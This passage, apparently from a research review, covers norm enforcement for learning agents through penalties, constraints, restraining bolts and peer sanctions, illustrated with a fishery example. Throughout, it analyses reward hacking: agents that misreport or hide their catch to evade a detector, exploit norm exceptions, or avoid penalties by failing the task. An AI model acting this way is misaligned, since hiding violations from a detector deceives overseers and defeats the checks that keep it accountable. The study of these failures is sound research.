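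As a remedy, Laidlaw and colleagues subtract from the proxy a further amount that grows as the agent's action frequencies move away from those of the base policy. They proved that this guarantees a minimum improvement in the true reward, and the method worked better than the usual one in simulations that included traffic control and pandemic management. In the fishery, this remedy would rule out misreporting, because the base policy never misreports. It would also rule out compliance if the agents had never complied before, so it suits norms that agents already keep some of the time.

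### What a finite evaluation leaves out

Economists have studied a similar problem in employee pay. In the multitask model of Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991), an employee divides effort among several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. Paying for measured results then draws effort away from the unmeasured tasks. For instance, a teacher whose salary depends on test scores may spend less time on anything the tests leave out.

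Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this model to AI agents. They start from five axioms:

- The quality of the agent's work has several dimensions.
- The evaluation has fewer dimensions than the quality.
- The agent responds to the evaluation.
- The agent's resources are finite.
- When the agent can combine tools, the number of quality dimensions grows with the number of pairs of tools, because pairs can interact.

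The main result also needs an assumption about behaviour that is not among the axioms. The agent acts as if it mixed the evaluator's priorities with the designer's. If s is the share of its behaviour that the evaluation drives, w is the importance of a dimension to the designer, and r is its weight in the evaluation, the agent gives the dimension a weight of

s·r + (1 − s)·w if the evaluation measures it, and

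(1 − s)·w if it does not.

Wang and Huang prove that such an agent puts less effort into the unmeasured dimensions than the designer wants, and that the overall result is worse. They credit the qualitative conclusion to Holmström and Milgrom. They add that the evaluator of an AI system is often a known program, so a designer can compute its weights and predict before deployment which dimensions the agent will neglect.

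The result shows that some distortion will occur, but it may be small. Suppose an agent divides its effort between limiting its catch, which the detector measures, and reporting honestly, which the detector does not measure. Both matter equally (w = 1, with r = 1 for the catch), and the value of each grows with the square root of the effort, so the designer would want an even split. With s = 0.5, the agent puts 80% of its effort into limiting the catch, and the total value is 5% below the best possible. With s = 0.1, the loss is about 0.1%.

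The proof also assumes that the first bit of effort on every dimension is extremely valuable. Wang and Huang claim the result holds without this assumption too, but it can fail if the designer would want all the effort to go into a measured dimension, because the agent then does exactly what the designer wants.

A more serious objection to the axiom of finite evaluation is that a single number can rank outcomes perfectly for a given task, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out. If a detector reported the exact total harm, it would combine many dimensions into one number without distortion. Distortion arises when something that matters has no weight, or the wrong weight, in the score. Wang and Huang build this misweighting into their formula for the agent's weights, but it doesn't follow from the number of dimensions.

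Their other proposition is that the share of quality dimensions a designer can check falls towards zero as tools are added, unless the number of checks grows as fast as the number of pairs of tools. If every pair interacts, 10 tools create at least 55 dimensions and 100 tools at least 5,050. A designer who can run five checks per tool covers up to 91% of the dimensions with 10 tools, but at most 10% with 100.

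Wang and Huang have not proved their conclusion that hacking becomes more severe without limit. Their argument assumes that distortion always grows as coverage falls, which their main result does not establish. In their own model, distortion can shrink as coverage falls. If the evaluation measures nothing, every dimension has the weight (1 − s)·w, so the agent's priorities match the designer's. With s = 0.5 and the other numbers as before, the loss is 5% when the evaluation covers half the dimensions, 3.5% when it covers a tenth, and 0.5% when it covers a hundredth.

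This odd result arises because the agent in the model keeps some of the designer's preferences about whatever nobody measures. That may be true of a language model whose earlier training taught it to be honest. A fishing agent that learns only from r' has no such preferences. Its s is 1, which the theorem excludes, and it has no reason to put effort into honest reports.

So far the agent has only moved its effort around, and the evaluation has stayed the same. The misreporting agent also corrupts the information that the detector uses. Wang and Huang call the first situation the Goodhart regime and the second the Campbell regime, after the social scientist Donald Campbell. They conjecture that an agent moves from the first to the second at some threshold of capability, where degrading the evaluation begins to benefit it more than further honest work. They also conjecture that, past this threshold,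 the designer may be worse off with a more capable agent than with a less capable one.

Wang and Huang acknowledge that neither conjecture has a complete proof. Both conjectures assume that the work of more capable agents is harder to evaluate. The argument for the threshold also requires the advantage of manipulation to grow steadily with capability, which Wang and Huang have not verified. Capability matters little in the fishing example, because an agent loses 1 ton by filing a false report and saves 10. Even a very simple learner gains from a false report if it can file one.

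### When the other agents adapt

All of these models have one agent and one evaluator. When several agents learn together, a detector that worked at the start can stop tracking the norm because the other agents have changed. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) lists five ways agents can undermine one another's metrics.

Accidental steering requires no bad intent. In one of Manheim's models, each agent's metric is its own output, but its success at its actual goal depends on the total output of all agents. That success increases as the total rises to a threshold, then collapses beyond it. Manheim gives the example of fishing fleets in separate regions that each see only their local stock while the whole fish population nears collapse.

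The five-agent lake can fail in the same way. The detector allows each agent 10 tons, which is right for five agents and a full lake. Then a sixth agent arrives and also takes 10 tons. The agents leave 40 tons, which grow back to only 80. In the next month they leave 20 tons, which grow back to 40, and in the third month there are not enough fish for everyone's quota. The norm is to take no more than a fair share of what the lake can replace. With six agents that share is about 8 tons, so all six are breaking the norm, but the detector never fires because none of them takes more than 10.

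The pricing penalty has a similar weakness, because the market average rises along with the colluding platforms' prices.

Manheim's other failure modes involve conflict:

- Coordination failure: agents with compatible goals waste resources by competing with each other.
- Adversarial optimisation: an agent exploits the gaps in another agent's model of the world.
- Input spoofing and filtering: an agent supplies false evidence or holds back true evidence.
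- Goal co-option: an agent gains control of the system that another agent runs on, and changes its reward, data or outputs.

Filtering matters most for norms that depend on reports. An agent that cannot forge a record may still choose which catches to land where inspectors can see them. The gap between the detector and the norm can also grow by itself if the designer retrains the detector on the violations it has recorded. Manheim cites a program that predicts high crime in certain districts. The police patrol those districts more and find more crime there, and the new figures reinforce the program's predictions. A fishery detector trained on its own records would likewise learn more about open over-fishing and nothing about misreporting.

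Manheim supports the list with simplified models and examples, not measurements. In one well-known real example, two simple pricing programs on Amazon kept reacting to each other until a biology textbook was priced at tens of millions of dollars. He described the failures seen by 2018 as minimally disruptive and expected worse from more capable agents. His models show how a detector can stop tracking the norm, but not how often learning agents cause this.

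### Whether learning finds the gap

The same limit applies to the theory of hackability. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition counts every pair of policies that the proxy ranks wrongly, even if no learner would ever choose either one. With the improved detector that caught every violation, the proxy was hackable, but the policy that scored best on it still kept the quota. The definition also counts behaviour with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, which does little damage and which Skalse and colleagues suggest is very unlikely to arise by accident.

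A penalty that agents game can also be better than no penalty. In the version of the fishery where open over-fishing did 16 units of harm, the agent misreported and the true reward was 8. Without the penalty, it would have over-fished openly and the true reward would have been 0. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) distinguish doing harm from falling short of the best outcome. They would compare an agent's results with what would have happened if nobody had deployed it. For a norm penalty, the corresponding comparison is with the same agents and no penalty. By that comparison, the penalty in the original example does harm, because it lowers the true reward from 8 to 6.

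Whether agents hack a penalty therefore depends on what they can do and what they try. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* argues that an imperfect score is hacked only if an optimiser can exploit it, but that the optimiser doesn't have to understand the flaw. Suppose the fishing agent misreports once in a thousand times and otherwise keeps its quota, and each round of training scales the probability of each option in proportion to its reward. Misreporting earns 15 and compliance 10, so the odds of misreporting grow by half each round. After 18 rounds, the agent misreports more often than it complies. If it had never misreported, this training would not have changed its behaviour.

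Supporters of the two views disagree most about whether designers can close the gaps that agents exploit. Someone who trusts deterrence can argue that a designer should close the obvious gaps, and that an agent with no way to misreport will not learn to do it. Agents had no way to misreport in the experiments where penalties worked. A supporter of the Goodhart view replies that nobody knows all the gaps in advance, and that training searches for them efficiently. Some evidence supports this reply. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built flawed proxies by hand for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. Trained agents have also learned to game the taxes in a simulated economy.

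Skalse and colleagues concluded from their theorem that designers should restrict the available policies, limit how hard the agents optimise, or stop relying on reward alone. One alternative they name is constrained reinforcement learning, which treats a norm as a limit instead of a penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues doubt that this solves the problem, because the designer then has to specify the constraints correctly instead of the reward.

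## The case for treating norms as constraints instead of costs

The deterrence condition shows how large a fixed penalty must be to deter a violation with a known gain, but an agent that finds a larger gain than the designer expected will break the norm and accept the penalty. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, gives this as the main reason for keeping violations out of the reward. If the reward for a task has no upper limit, some reward may outweigh any penalty the designer chooses. On this view, a norm is an obligation that an agent should not be able to break in exchange for any amount of reward.

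Multiplying the reward by zero after a violation would avoid having to choose a penalty size, but Alcaraz rejects this too. When the reward for a step is negative, the agent would gain by violating a norm, because its reward would rise to zero. A second violation in the same step would also add no penalty.

The argument for constraints is weaker where rewards are limited. An agent can't catch more fish than the lake holds, so a designer could in principle set the penalty λ above any possible gain from a violation. But the designer would have to know that limit, and constraint methods aim to work without that knowledge.

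### A penalty that adjusts to a limit

Constrained reinforcement learning separates the norm from the task in the statement of the problem: maximise the expected reward, subject to at most b expected violations per episode. A common method still subtracts λ for each violation the detector registers, but a program changes λ after every round of training:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(violations − b))

Here "violations" is the average number detected per episode in that round, and η sets how fast λ changes. The penalty λ, called a multiplier in this setting, rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while the agent stays below it.

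Suppose the limit in the two-month fishery is one violation in ten episodes (b = 0.1), with η = 2 and λ starting at 0, and the agent switches at once to whichever option earns more. Over-fishing gains 6 tons, so the agent over-fishes in every episode of the first four rounds. Each of these rounds raises λ by 1.8, to 7.2 after the fourth. The penalty now exceeds the gain, so the agent complies, and λ falls by 0.2 a round until it drops below 6 and the agent over-fishes again. From then on, it over-fishes in one round out of ten, which matches the limit.

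The designer didn't need to know that the gain was 6 tons. If it had been 100, λ would have kept rising until it passed 100. However, only the average over many rounds meets the limit. In any single round this agent over-fishes either always or never, so a designer who stopped training at the wrong moment would deploy one that always over-fishes. (A learner that changes its policy gradually would swing less.)

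A limit above zero also leaves agents some room to trade violations for reward, because an agent allowed one violation in ten will use it where it gains the most. If the limit b is 0, the penalty weight λ never falls, and it rises until the detector stops firing.

The multiplier depends on detected violations, so detector errors change how strictly the norm is enforced. If the detector finds only three violations in ten, a limit of 0.1 detected violations per episode permits one real violation every three episodes. False alarms make the limit too strict. If the detector fires on compliant agents in 10% of episodes and the limit b is 0.05, an agent that never over-fishes still exceeds it. λ then rises indefinitely, giving the agent a growing incentive to do anything that lowers the count, such as not fishing at all.

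### Comparing violations before rewards

Alcaraz's agent tracks norm violations separately from task reward instead of combining them into one score. After each action, it receives the task reward and a separate −1 for every norm it has broken. It uses Q-learning to estimate both the future reward and the future violations for each action. It then keeps only the actions with the fewest expected violations and takes the one with the highest expected reward. This rule is called lexicographic because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

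In one of Alcaraz's examples, a customer is waiting for a self-driving taxi at the roadside, close to a car park. Stopping on the road has an expected reward of 100 but breaks a parking norm. Driving to the car park has an expected reward of 80 at 70 km/h, 60 at 50 km/h and 40 at 30 km/h, but 70 km/h is over the speed limit. The agent discards the two options that break a norm and drives to the car park at 50 km/h.

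A program decides whether each norm applies by weighing arguments from the taxi company and the police. Normally, the company's argument that taxis may stop on the road creates an exception, but the police's argument that there is a car park nearby cancels it.

Alcaraz trained the agent for 2 million steps on a small grid, where it had to deliver a passenger without speeding, stopping on the road or driving on the pavement. It scored 77, and the best possible score without violations was 79. In a version with no time penalty until the taxi had a passenger, it reached the best possible score without violations, 140.5. These results show that the rule can work, but they don't show that it works better than a penalty, because Alcaraz did not train a fixed-penalty agent on the same grid.

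Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, had already trained agents with violations as a separate objective and reported that the method worked whatever the size of the punishment. We would expect this from a lexicographic rule, because it compares punishments only with each other.

Suppose the fishery's designer set a penalty of 20 tons for breaking the quota, but the agents now fish a much larger lake, where breaking it gains an agent 100 tons. At first, an agent can only keep to the quota or over-fish openly. Later it finds a way to hide the extra catch from the detector, which reduces its gain by 10 tons but harms the lake just as much as over-fishing openly.

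| Option | Gain | Detected violations | Gain after a penalty of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the quota | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Over-fish openly | 100 | 1 | 80 |
| Over-fish and hide the catch | 90 | 0 | 90 |

With only the first two options, the fixed-penalty agent over-fishes, because 80 is more than 0, while the lexicographic agent keeps the quota. The constraint prevents a violation that the fixed penalty was too small to deter. Once hiding is possible, both agents hide the catch. The fixed-penalty agent hides it because 90 is the highest number in its column. Keeping the quota and hiding the catch both result in no detected violations, so the lexicographic agent chooses hiding for its higher reward. The adjustable penalty has the same result, because λ stops rising once the agent hides its catch and the detector stops detecting violations.

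The lexicographic agent will hide its catch for a smaller gain than the fixed-penalty agent will. If hiding gained only 50 tons, the fixed-penalty agent would keep over-fishing openly, where the designer can see it. The lexicographic agent would hide the catch even for a gain of 1 ton. A constraint therefore leaves the proxy as hackable as before and can make evasion more likely when the detector has a gap.

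### When the strict order is too strict

A lexicographic agent uses reward only to choose between actions that tie on violations. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) describes a self-driving car whose most important norm is to avoid collisions. The car never leaves the garage, because every trip carries some risk of a collision.

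According to a 1983 result, a large enough weight on the more important goals reproduces the strict order. In practice, the weight may have to be enormous. If a car earns 10 points for a trip that raises the chance of a collision by one in a million, the collision penalty must exceed 10 million points to keep the car in the garage. A designer who wants the car to be useful would choose a smaller penalty, and so accept some risk of collision in exchange for trips.

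Strictness also causes trouble during learning. Estimates of future violations are rarely exact, so two equally compliant actions may receive slightly different estimates by chance. The agent then discards the one that appears less compliant, even if it has a far higher reward.

Alcaraz's remedy is to give the agent a tolerance for expected violations. Suppose one action has no expected violations and a reward of 10, another has 0.2 and 15, and a third has 1 and 20. A strict agent takes the first, but one with a tolerance of 0.3 takes the second. In a test on the grid, an agent with a tolerance of 1 took a short cut across the pavement and earned more reward than the strict agent, but committed one violation. Because the tolerance applies separately to each decision, it doesn't limit the total number of violations. It also lets the agent trade violations for reward within the tolerance, which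 the strict rule was meant to prevent.

### Restraining bolts

A restraining bolt, proposed by De Giacomo and colleagues in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (2018), adds rewards for a history of events instead of for a single action. The designer describes the desired behaviour in temporal logic, which has operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until", and the agent earns a reward when its history satisfies the description. The bolt can use information that the agent lacks, such as the guests' ages when a robot must not serve alcohol to minors.

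Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) found in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* that rewarding compliance works badly for norms that apply only under some condition. An agent complies with such a norm whenever the condition is absent, so it earns the reward at each of those steps and has a reason to prolong the episode.

In their example, a merchant must not cut wood on the way to market. With a discount factor of 0.9, no reward for each compliant step works, because it has to be above 103 to stop the merchant from cutting wood, but below 60 or the merchant does better by staying in a dangerous area and repeatedly failing to escape from bandits.

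The normative restraining bolt therefore describes violations and punishes them. In the merchant example, any punishment above 103 for cutting wood is then enough, because the agent no longer gains anything by delaying.

For the fishery, a norm might require an agent that exceeds its quota to report the excess before the month ends. The violation is "exceeds the quota, then does not report before the month ends". A program turns this description into an automaton, a machine that reads events one at a time. Here it has three states: nothing owed, report owed and norm violated. When the automaton reaches the last state, the agent loses a set amount of reward and the automaton resets. The agent also observes the automaton's state, so it can learn that a report is due.

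This design enforces a norm with a penalty, so the designer still has to find the right penalty size. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025) calculate it in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, using multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL), in which an agent keeps separate values for several goals. The designer ranks the norms. An algorithm then finds every policy that would be best under some set of penalties, picks the one that respects the ranking, and calculates the smallest penalties that make it the best. An optimal agent trained with these penalties violates the top norm as few times as possible, then the next norm as few times as possible, with violations counting less the later they occur.

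In the main experiment, the merchant's higher-ranked norm was to reach the market before sunset, and its lower-ranked norm was to avoid dangerous areas, one of which lay across every route to the market. The algorithm set punishments of 15.5 for arriving late and 57.5 for entering danger. The lower-ranked norm needed the larger punishment, probably because the merchant gains from reaching the market anyway but gives up resources by avoiding danger. The trained merchant crossed the unavoidable dangerous area but went around another, although the dangerous route offered more resources. With only the danger norm, it circled near its home until time ran out.

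Separate values also let a designer suspend a norm without retraining the agent. But the computation for these two norms on a small map took about 2.5 hours and up to 256 GB of memory, and the amount of computation can grow exponentially with the number of states.

The 2026 paper on deep reinforcement learning replaces the exact calculation with a trial-and-error search for punishments. It tests this on a version of Pac-Man in which the player earns 10 points for each food pellet, 500 for clearing the maze and 200 for each ghost it eats after taking a power pellet. One norm forbids eating ghosts. Another, with higher priority, requires the player to eat a ghost before its score reaches 100. An agent under both norms does best by eating exactly one ghost.

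For each set of norms, the researchers tried 100 combinations of punishments between 50 and 5,000, and trained five policies for each combination. With the ban alone, the search settled on a punishment of 1,637 per ghost, about eight times what a ghost is worth. They then trained new agents with the chosen punishments, using PPO and DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning:

| Norms | Learner | Ghosts eaten against the ban, per game | Failures to eat a ghost in time, per game | Games won | Average score |
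|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | 3.71 | 0.65 | 84% | 1,490 |
| None | PPO | 3.64 | 0.73 | 85% | 1,498 |
| Ban only | DQN | 0.009 | – | 93% | 869 |
| Ban only | PPO | 0.005 | – | 89% | 839 |
| Both | DQN | 0.09 | 0.41 | 18% | 44 |
| Both | PPO | 1.03 | 0.04 | 82% | 909 |

Under the ban, the agents ate almost no ghosts. Their scores fell, mainly because they no longer earned points from ghosts, but they won slightly more games. With both norms, PPO came close to the ideal of one ghost per game.

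DQN did badly with both norms. It ate a ghost in fewer than one game in ten and failed to eat one in time in about four games in ten. In the remaining games, at least half of the total, it must have stayed below 100 points, so the duty to eat a ghost never came due. The agent avoided punishment largely by failing at the task, as the penalised networks in *NormGym* did.

The researchers also chose punishments that allowed slightly more violations of an important norm if this prevented many violations of a lesser one. When they made the ranking of the norms stricter, compliance with the top norm improved only slightly, while compliance with the lower one got much worse.

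These experiments provide little evidence about faulty detectors, because the game itself records which ghost the player has eaten. Neufeld and colleagues acknowledge that a detector trained to recognise such events from images could miss violations or punish innocent acts. They expect such errors to slow training and produce worse policies.

### Exceptions, unavoidable violations and other agents

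If a norm has exceptions, an agent can exploit them even when the detector is exact. In one of Alcaraz's tests, speeding was allowed when the taxi was running late, and the agent learned to wait until evening so that it could drive fast. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. A similar case is a tram that may speed only when it is behind schedule. It waits at a stop to collect more passengers, then speeds to make up the time, and the detector correctly reports no violation.

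In Alcaraz's solution, the agent also estimates whether its own actions will trigger an exception. It first avoids benefiting from exceptions it has caused, and only then considers reward. In six small test cases, an agent that only maximised reward behaved as intended in one. An agent using the basic version of the solution did so in four, and one using the most elaborate version did so in all six. Alcaraz built the cases by hand to represent different forms of norm avoidance, so they don't show how well the solution would handle exceptions nobody had thought of.

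Sometimes every available action breaks a norm. The lexicographic agent then chooses the action with the fewest violations, regardless of how serious they are. If a fishing agent cannot avoid exceeding its quota, going over by 1 ton and by 60 tons both count as one violation, so it takes the extra 60 tons for the higher reward. Alcaraz lets the designer rank norms or give them different weights. The weights must then reflect how much harm each violation does, so the designer still has to decide how violations trade off against each other, though not against reward.

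Other agents can make violations unavoidable too. Suppose the norm requires the lake to hold at least 50 tons at the end of each month. If four agents take 15 tons each from a full lake, only 40 tons remain before the fifth fishes. The fifth agent then breaks the norm whatever it does. Under the lexicographic rule, it should take as much as it can unless a smaller catch would prevent later violations.

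A personal quota avoids this problem, because each agent can comply whatever the others do. But if only some agents are constrained, they keep to 10 tons while the others learn to take the fish they leave behind. The taxi, merchant and Pac-Man experiments each trained a single agent, so none tested how other learners would respond to a constrained agent.

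## The case for letting agents enforce norms on each other

A fishing agent that keeps to its quota while others take the fish it leaves has good reason to try to stop them. Supporters of the fourth view would let it sanction them. They argue that if agents learn both to comply with a norm and to sanction violators, the norm can last without a central detector that catches every violation.

Suppose each of an over-fisher's four neighbours has a 30% chance of noticing a violation. If they miss violations independently, at least one of them notices 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴). A fine above about 8 tons then deters a gain of 6 tons, whereas a single detector with the same 30% chance needed a fine above 20 tons. But if all four neighbours miss the same violations, they detect no more than one would. The calculation also assumes that whoever notices a violation will punish it.

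### Why agents leave the punishing to others

An agent that punishes violations usually loses something, while everyone who suffers from the violations shares the benefit. In the two-month fishery, each of the other four agents lost 4 tons when one over-fished. Suppose one of the four can stop the violator from over-fishing next season by fining it now, but loses 5 tons by doing so. The four together save 16 tons, but the punisher saves only 4 and ends up 1 ton worse off. If the punisher lost only 3 tons by imposing the fine, it would come out ahead even without help, yet each of the four would still prefer that another did it.

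Enforcement is a public good, which benefits every member of a group whether or not that member helped provide it. Agents that comply with the norm but leave punishment to others are second-order free riders.

*Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) describes several possible remedies. A group can adopt a metanorm, a rule to punish those who fail to punish, but then somebody has to punish those who ignore the metanorm, and so on endlessly. Members can pay into a fund for fines in advance, which shows who is unwilling to contribute before anyone has broken the norm. Punishers may also earn a good reputation, and with it better partners, or they can receive a reward for each justified punishment.

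Their experiments tested reputation and rewards. Five agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. After every round, agents could punish, in which case the punisher lost 10 points and the target lost 3. Punishing a defector raised an agent's public reputation by 2, while punishing a cooperator lowered it by 3. In some versions, agents chose their partners by reputation.

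No population learned to punish defectors or to cooperate when agents got 7 points back for punishing, a net loss of 3. When they got 12 points back, a net gain of 2, every population learned to cooperate. Reputation and the choice of partners did not make up for the 3-point loss.

The target loses only 3 points, so at least 9 of the 12 must come from outside the group. A designer can create points freely in a simulation, but a reward in money or fish needs a source.

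Dasgupta and Musolesi also compared direct punishment, where agents punish their own partners, with third-party punishment, where agents punish players in games they took no part in. Third-party punishment led to more cooperation than direct punishment, and combining the two led to the most cooperation in the fewest episodes. But direct punishment alone gave the highest total reward, because those agents learned to punish only defectors and then rarely needed to.

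The agents were slow to learn to punish defectors rather than cooperators. For roughly the first 140 of 2,000 episodes, agents with direct punishment often punished cooperators, and cooperation began to rise quickly only around episode 350. Third-party punishers never entirely stopped punishing cooperators. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that cooperation spread so quickly in these populations that the agents met too few defectors to learn whom to punish.

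### Practice on a rule that doesn't matter

If agents punish badly because they lack practice, extra rules might help, even pointless ones. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) tested this in a foraging game. Eight agents gathered berries on a grid for 1,000 steps at a time. There were 24 kinds of berry, each worth 4 points, and one kind was poisonous. The poison took effect 100 steps after an agent ate it, after which every berry was worth only 1 point to that agent. The delay makes it hard for an agent to learn which berry caused the loss.

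Each agent could also fire a punishing beam, which cost it 20 points and cost the agent it hit 35. The researchers compared three conditions:

- No rule: hitting another agent never brought a reward.
- One taboo: an agent that ate the poisonous berry changed colour in the eyes of the others. Whoever then hit it collected the 35 points it lost, for a net gain of 15.
- Two taboos: eating one particular harmless berry had the same consequences as eating the poisonous one.

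Without a rule, the agents never learned to avoid the poison. In the groups with taboos, agents first stopped hitting unmarked agents, then became better at hitting marked ones, and only then ate fewer taboo berries. The deterrence condition with false alarms helps explain this order. A taboo berry gives an agent at most 4 points and a hit takes away 35, so to deter agents, eating the berry must raise the chance of a hit by more than 4/35, or about 11 percentage points. While agents fire at random, eating it does not raise that chance, so no agent has a reason to comply.

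At first, the groups with two taboos ate more forbidden berries and punished more than the groups with one. Later they ate fewer, although twice as many kinds were forbidden, and spent less time poisoned. In the published version of the study, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) argue that the silly rule gives agents more practice at enforcing rules in general, so they become better at enforcing the important one.

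The gain in total reward was temporary, with groups under the silly rule clearly ahead only in the third and fourth tenths of training. Even a justified hit lowers the group's total by 20 points, and punishing someone for eating a harmless berry prevents no poisoning directly. The improvement in the accuracy of punishment lasted longer. Some groups with one taboo relapsed into hitting innocent agents, and the group lost 55 points each time, but no group with two taboos relapsed. The reward advantage also tended to be larger when the poison was harder to identify, though not consistently.

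Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2019) had earlier given a different reason for silly rules. An agent deciding whether to stay in a group benefits from knowing whether the group enforces its important rules, and arbitrary rules that take little effort give it more chances to find out.

The foraging results only partly apply to the fishery. As Dasgupta and Musolesi point out, berries were plentiful and the game had no conflict between an agent's interest and the group's. Avoiding the poison benefited the agent itself, whereas keeping to a quota means giving up fish. The environment also served as a central detector that marked every violator without error, so the experiment tested only whether agents would learn to act on the marks.

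### What a boycott costs those who take part

The boycott scheme of Sun and colleagues does concern a shared resource. Five agents collect apples, and a tree dies if an agent takes more than 5 from it. The norm allows at most 3 apples at a time. Four agents always comply and the fifth takes up to 5. The boycott ratio B is the multiple of the violator's catch that comes off each compliant agent's reward. The number of apples collected per episode, before this deduction, was:

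| Boycott ratio B | Each compliant agent | Violator | Violator's gain over complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| No violator | 984.7 | – | – |
| 0 (no boycott) | 976.0 | 1,063.3 | +78.6 |
| 0.5 | 963.8 | 1,013.9 | +29.2 |
| 1.0 | 949.5 | 891.7 | −93.0 |
| 1.5 | 948.6 | 871.7 | −113.0 |
| 2.0 | 909.9 | 818.0 | −166.7 |

Without a boycott, the violator collects about 79 more apples than it would by complying. At a ratio of B = 1, it collects 93 fewer, so complying becomes the better choice. In a second game, where the violator is stronger than the other agents and a trained classifier has to identify it, B has to reach 1.5.

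The table also shows why agents might leave a boycott to others. At B = 1, each compliant agent gives up about 26 apples per episode of boycott. If the violator then starts complying, each gains only about 9 apples per episode compared with tolerating the violation. The boycott therefore leaves them better off only if one episode of it secures at least three episodes of compliance, and an agent that lets the others boycott gets the 9 apples without losing the 26. In the experiment, compliant agents joined in because the researchers had written the boycott into their rewards, although Sun and colleagues argue that such agents are highly motivated to join.

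The scheme also assumes that at least 80% of the agents comply. In a third experiment, eight of ten agents always complied, and the researchers measured what the other two earned under each combination of choices, with B = 2. Violating lost an agent 247 apples if the other complied, but only 5 if the other also violated. That second loss is so small that the boycott might well fail against three or four violators.

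### Sanctioning as the group does

In these experiments, the researchers decided what counted as a violation. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Classifier Norm Model, which leaves this decision to the group. All agents see a record of every occasion on which one agent could have punished another, including what the potential punisher saw and whether it punished. Each agent trains a classifier on this record to predict which behaviour the group would punish.

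An agent earns a bonus for punishing when its classifier predicts that the group would punish, and loses twice as much for punishing when the classifier predicts that the group would not. Not punishing earns nothing in either case. The bonus gives agents a motive to enforce norms, and the larger deduction discourages them from punishing acts that the group accepts.

The model was tested in two games in which agents have to do some work and also agree on what work to do. In one, 16 agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries, and each colour grows faster the more patches it occupies. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and the other half get twice as much from green. Planting takes time that an agent could spend eating. In the other game, agents must clean up one of two kinds of pollution before apples will grow, and no apples grow if they clean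 up both equally. In both games, an agent's colour shows what work it did last, or that it has recently eaten instead of working.

With the classifier and the bonus, the leading berry colour filled more than half the patches on average, and the agents earned more than ordinary learners in both games. The number of punishments stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the cleaning game, so Vinitsky and colleagues conclude that the improvement came from how the agents used punishment.

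The researchers had to stop training the classifiers after 50 million steps. When they kept training them in the cleaning game, the group's reward rose sharply and then fell back, and they could not establish why. One possible reason is that once agents stop doing something, the classifier gets no more examples of it and stops predicting that the group will punish it, so the behaviour returns. The third-party punishers in the Prisoner's Dilemma may have had a similar problem, since the spread of cooperation left them with little to learn from.

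Freezing the classifier avoids this but makes the norm harder to adapt. If a sixth agent started fishing the lake, the fair quota would fall from 10 tons to about 8, but the frozen classifier would still accept 10-ton catches.

Agents that learned only from the punishments they saw themselves did better than ordinary learners but worse than agents with the full public record. So although the method needs no central detector, it works best with a central archive that every agent can trust.

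The bonus rewards only agreement with the group, so the resulting norm may not be a good one. Some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred. If agents happen to plant blue early in training and punish those who plant nothing, the classifiers learn that pattern and the bonus reinforces it. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that in some games the method might select only harmful norms. In the fishery, agents that began by punishing small catches could end up enforcing a norm of over-fishing.

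### Language models with the power to punish

Language models have already learned from their training data that people punish free riders, so they might not need to discover enforcement by trial and error. The evidence so far is discouraging, though it concerns penalties stated to the models, not ones learned through training. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), by Piedrahita and colleagues, reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, become free riders in public goods games with sanctions. One would expect this from the public-good argument if an agent works out its own best move.

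In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) let groups of six agents write their own rules. All the agents ran on GPT-OSS-120B. Every ten turns, each agent could propose up to two amendments, which the group decided on by majority vote. In the public goods game, each agent received 10 tokens a round and chose how many to put into a pool, which grew by half and was then split equally. An agent could also spend a token to take 3 from another. Every ten rounds, the poorest agent was eliminated.

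Across 30 runs in three environments, no group proposed that agents should pay to punish one another, but 29 of the 30 adopted other penalties, such as a 5% deduction for contributing too little. These rules were written as if some authority would carry them out, but the simulation had none. The researchers attribute this to self-governing groups being reluctant to sanction their own members.

The result is weaker than the count of 30 runs suggests, because only the ten runs of the public goods game gave agents an action designed for punishment. Another ten were in a trading game with no way to punish, and the other ten were in a grid world where agents could attack or steal but had no separate punishing action. The published breakdown also counts only the rules that groups adopted, so it doesn't show whether agents proposed any that failed.

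For comparison, the researchers had a program search for good rules by generating, testing and modifying them. In the public goods game, it produced three rules: contribute all 10 tokens, spend one token to punish anyone who contributed less, and announce that you will contribute fully. Groups given these rules scored 0.47 on a combined measure of wealth and survival, compared with 0.38 for groups that wrote their own rules and 0.34 for groups with none.

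Niranjani and colleagues credit much of this advantage to punishment, but their detailed results show that the agents spent no tokens on punishment in any run of this game. The threat may have been enough. The instruction to contribute 10 tokens may equally have produced the whole advantage, since an obedient group needs little enforcement, whether its rules are good or bad. The researchers did not test that instruction alone. When they lowered the pool's multiplier to 0.75, so that contributing destroyed value, the groups with the three rules scored lower than those with none.

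### What peer enforcement depends on

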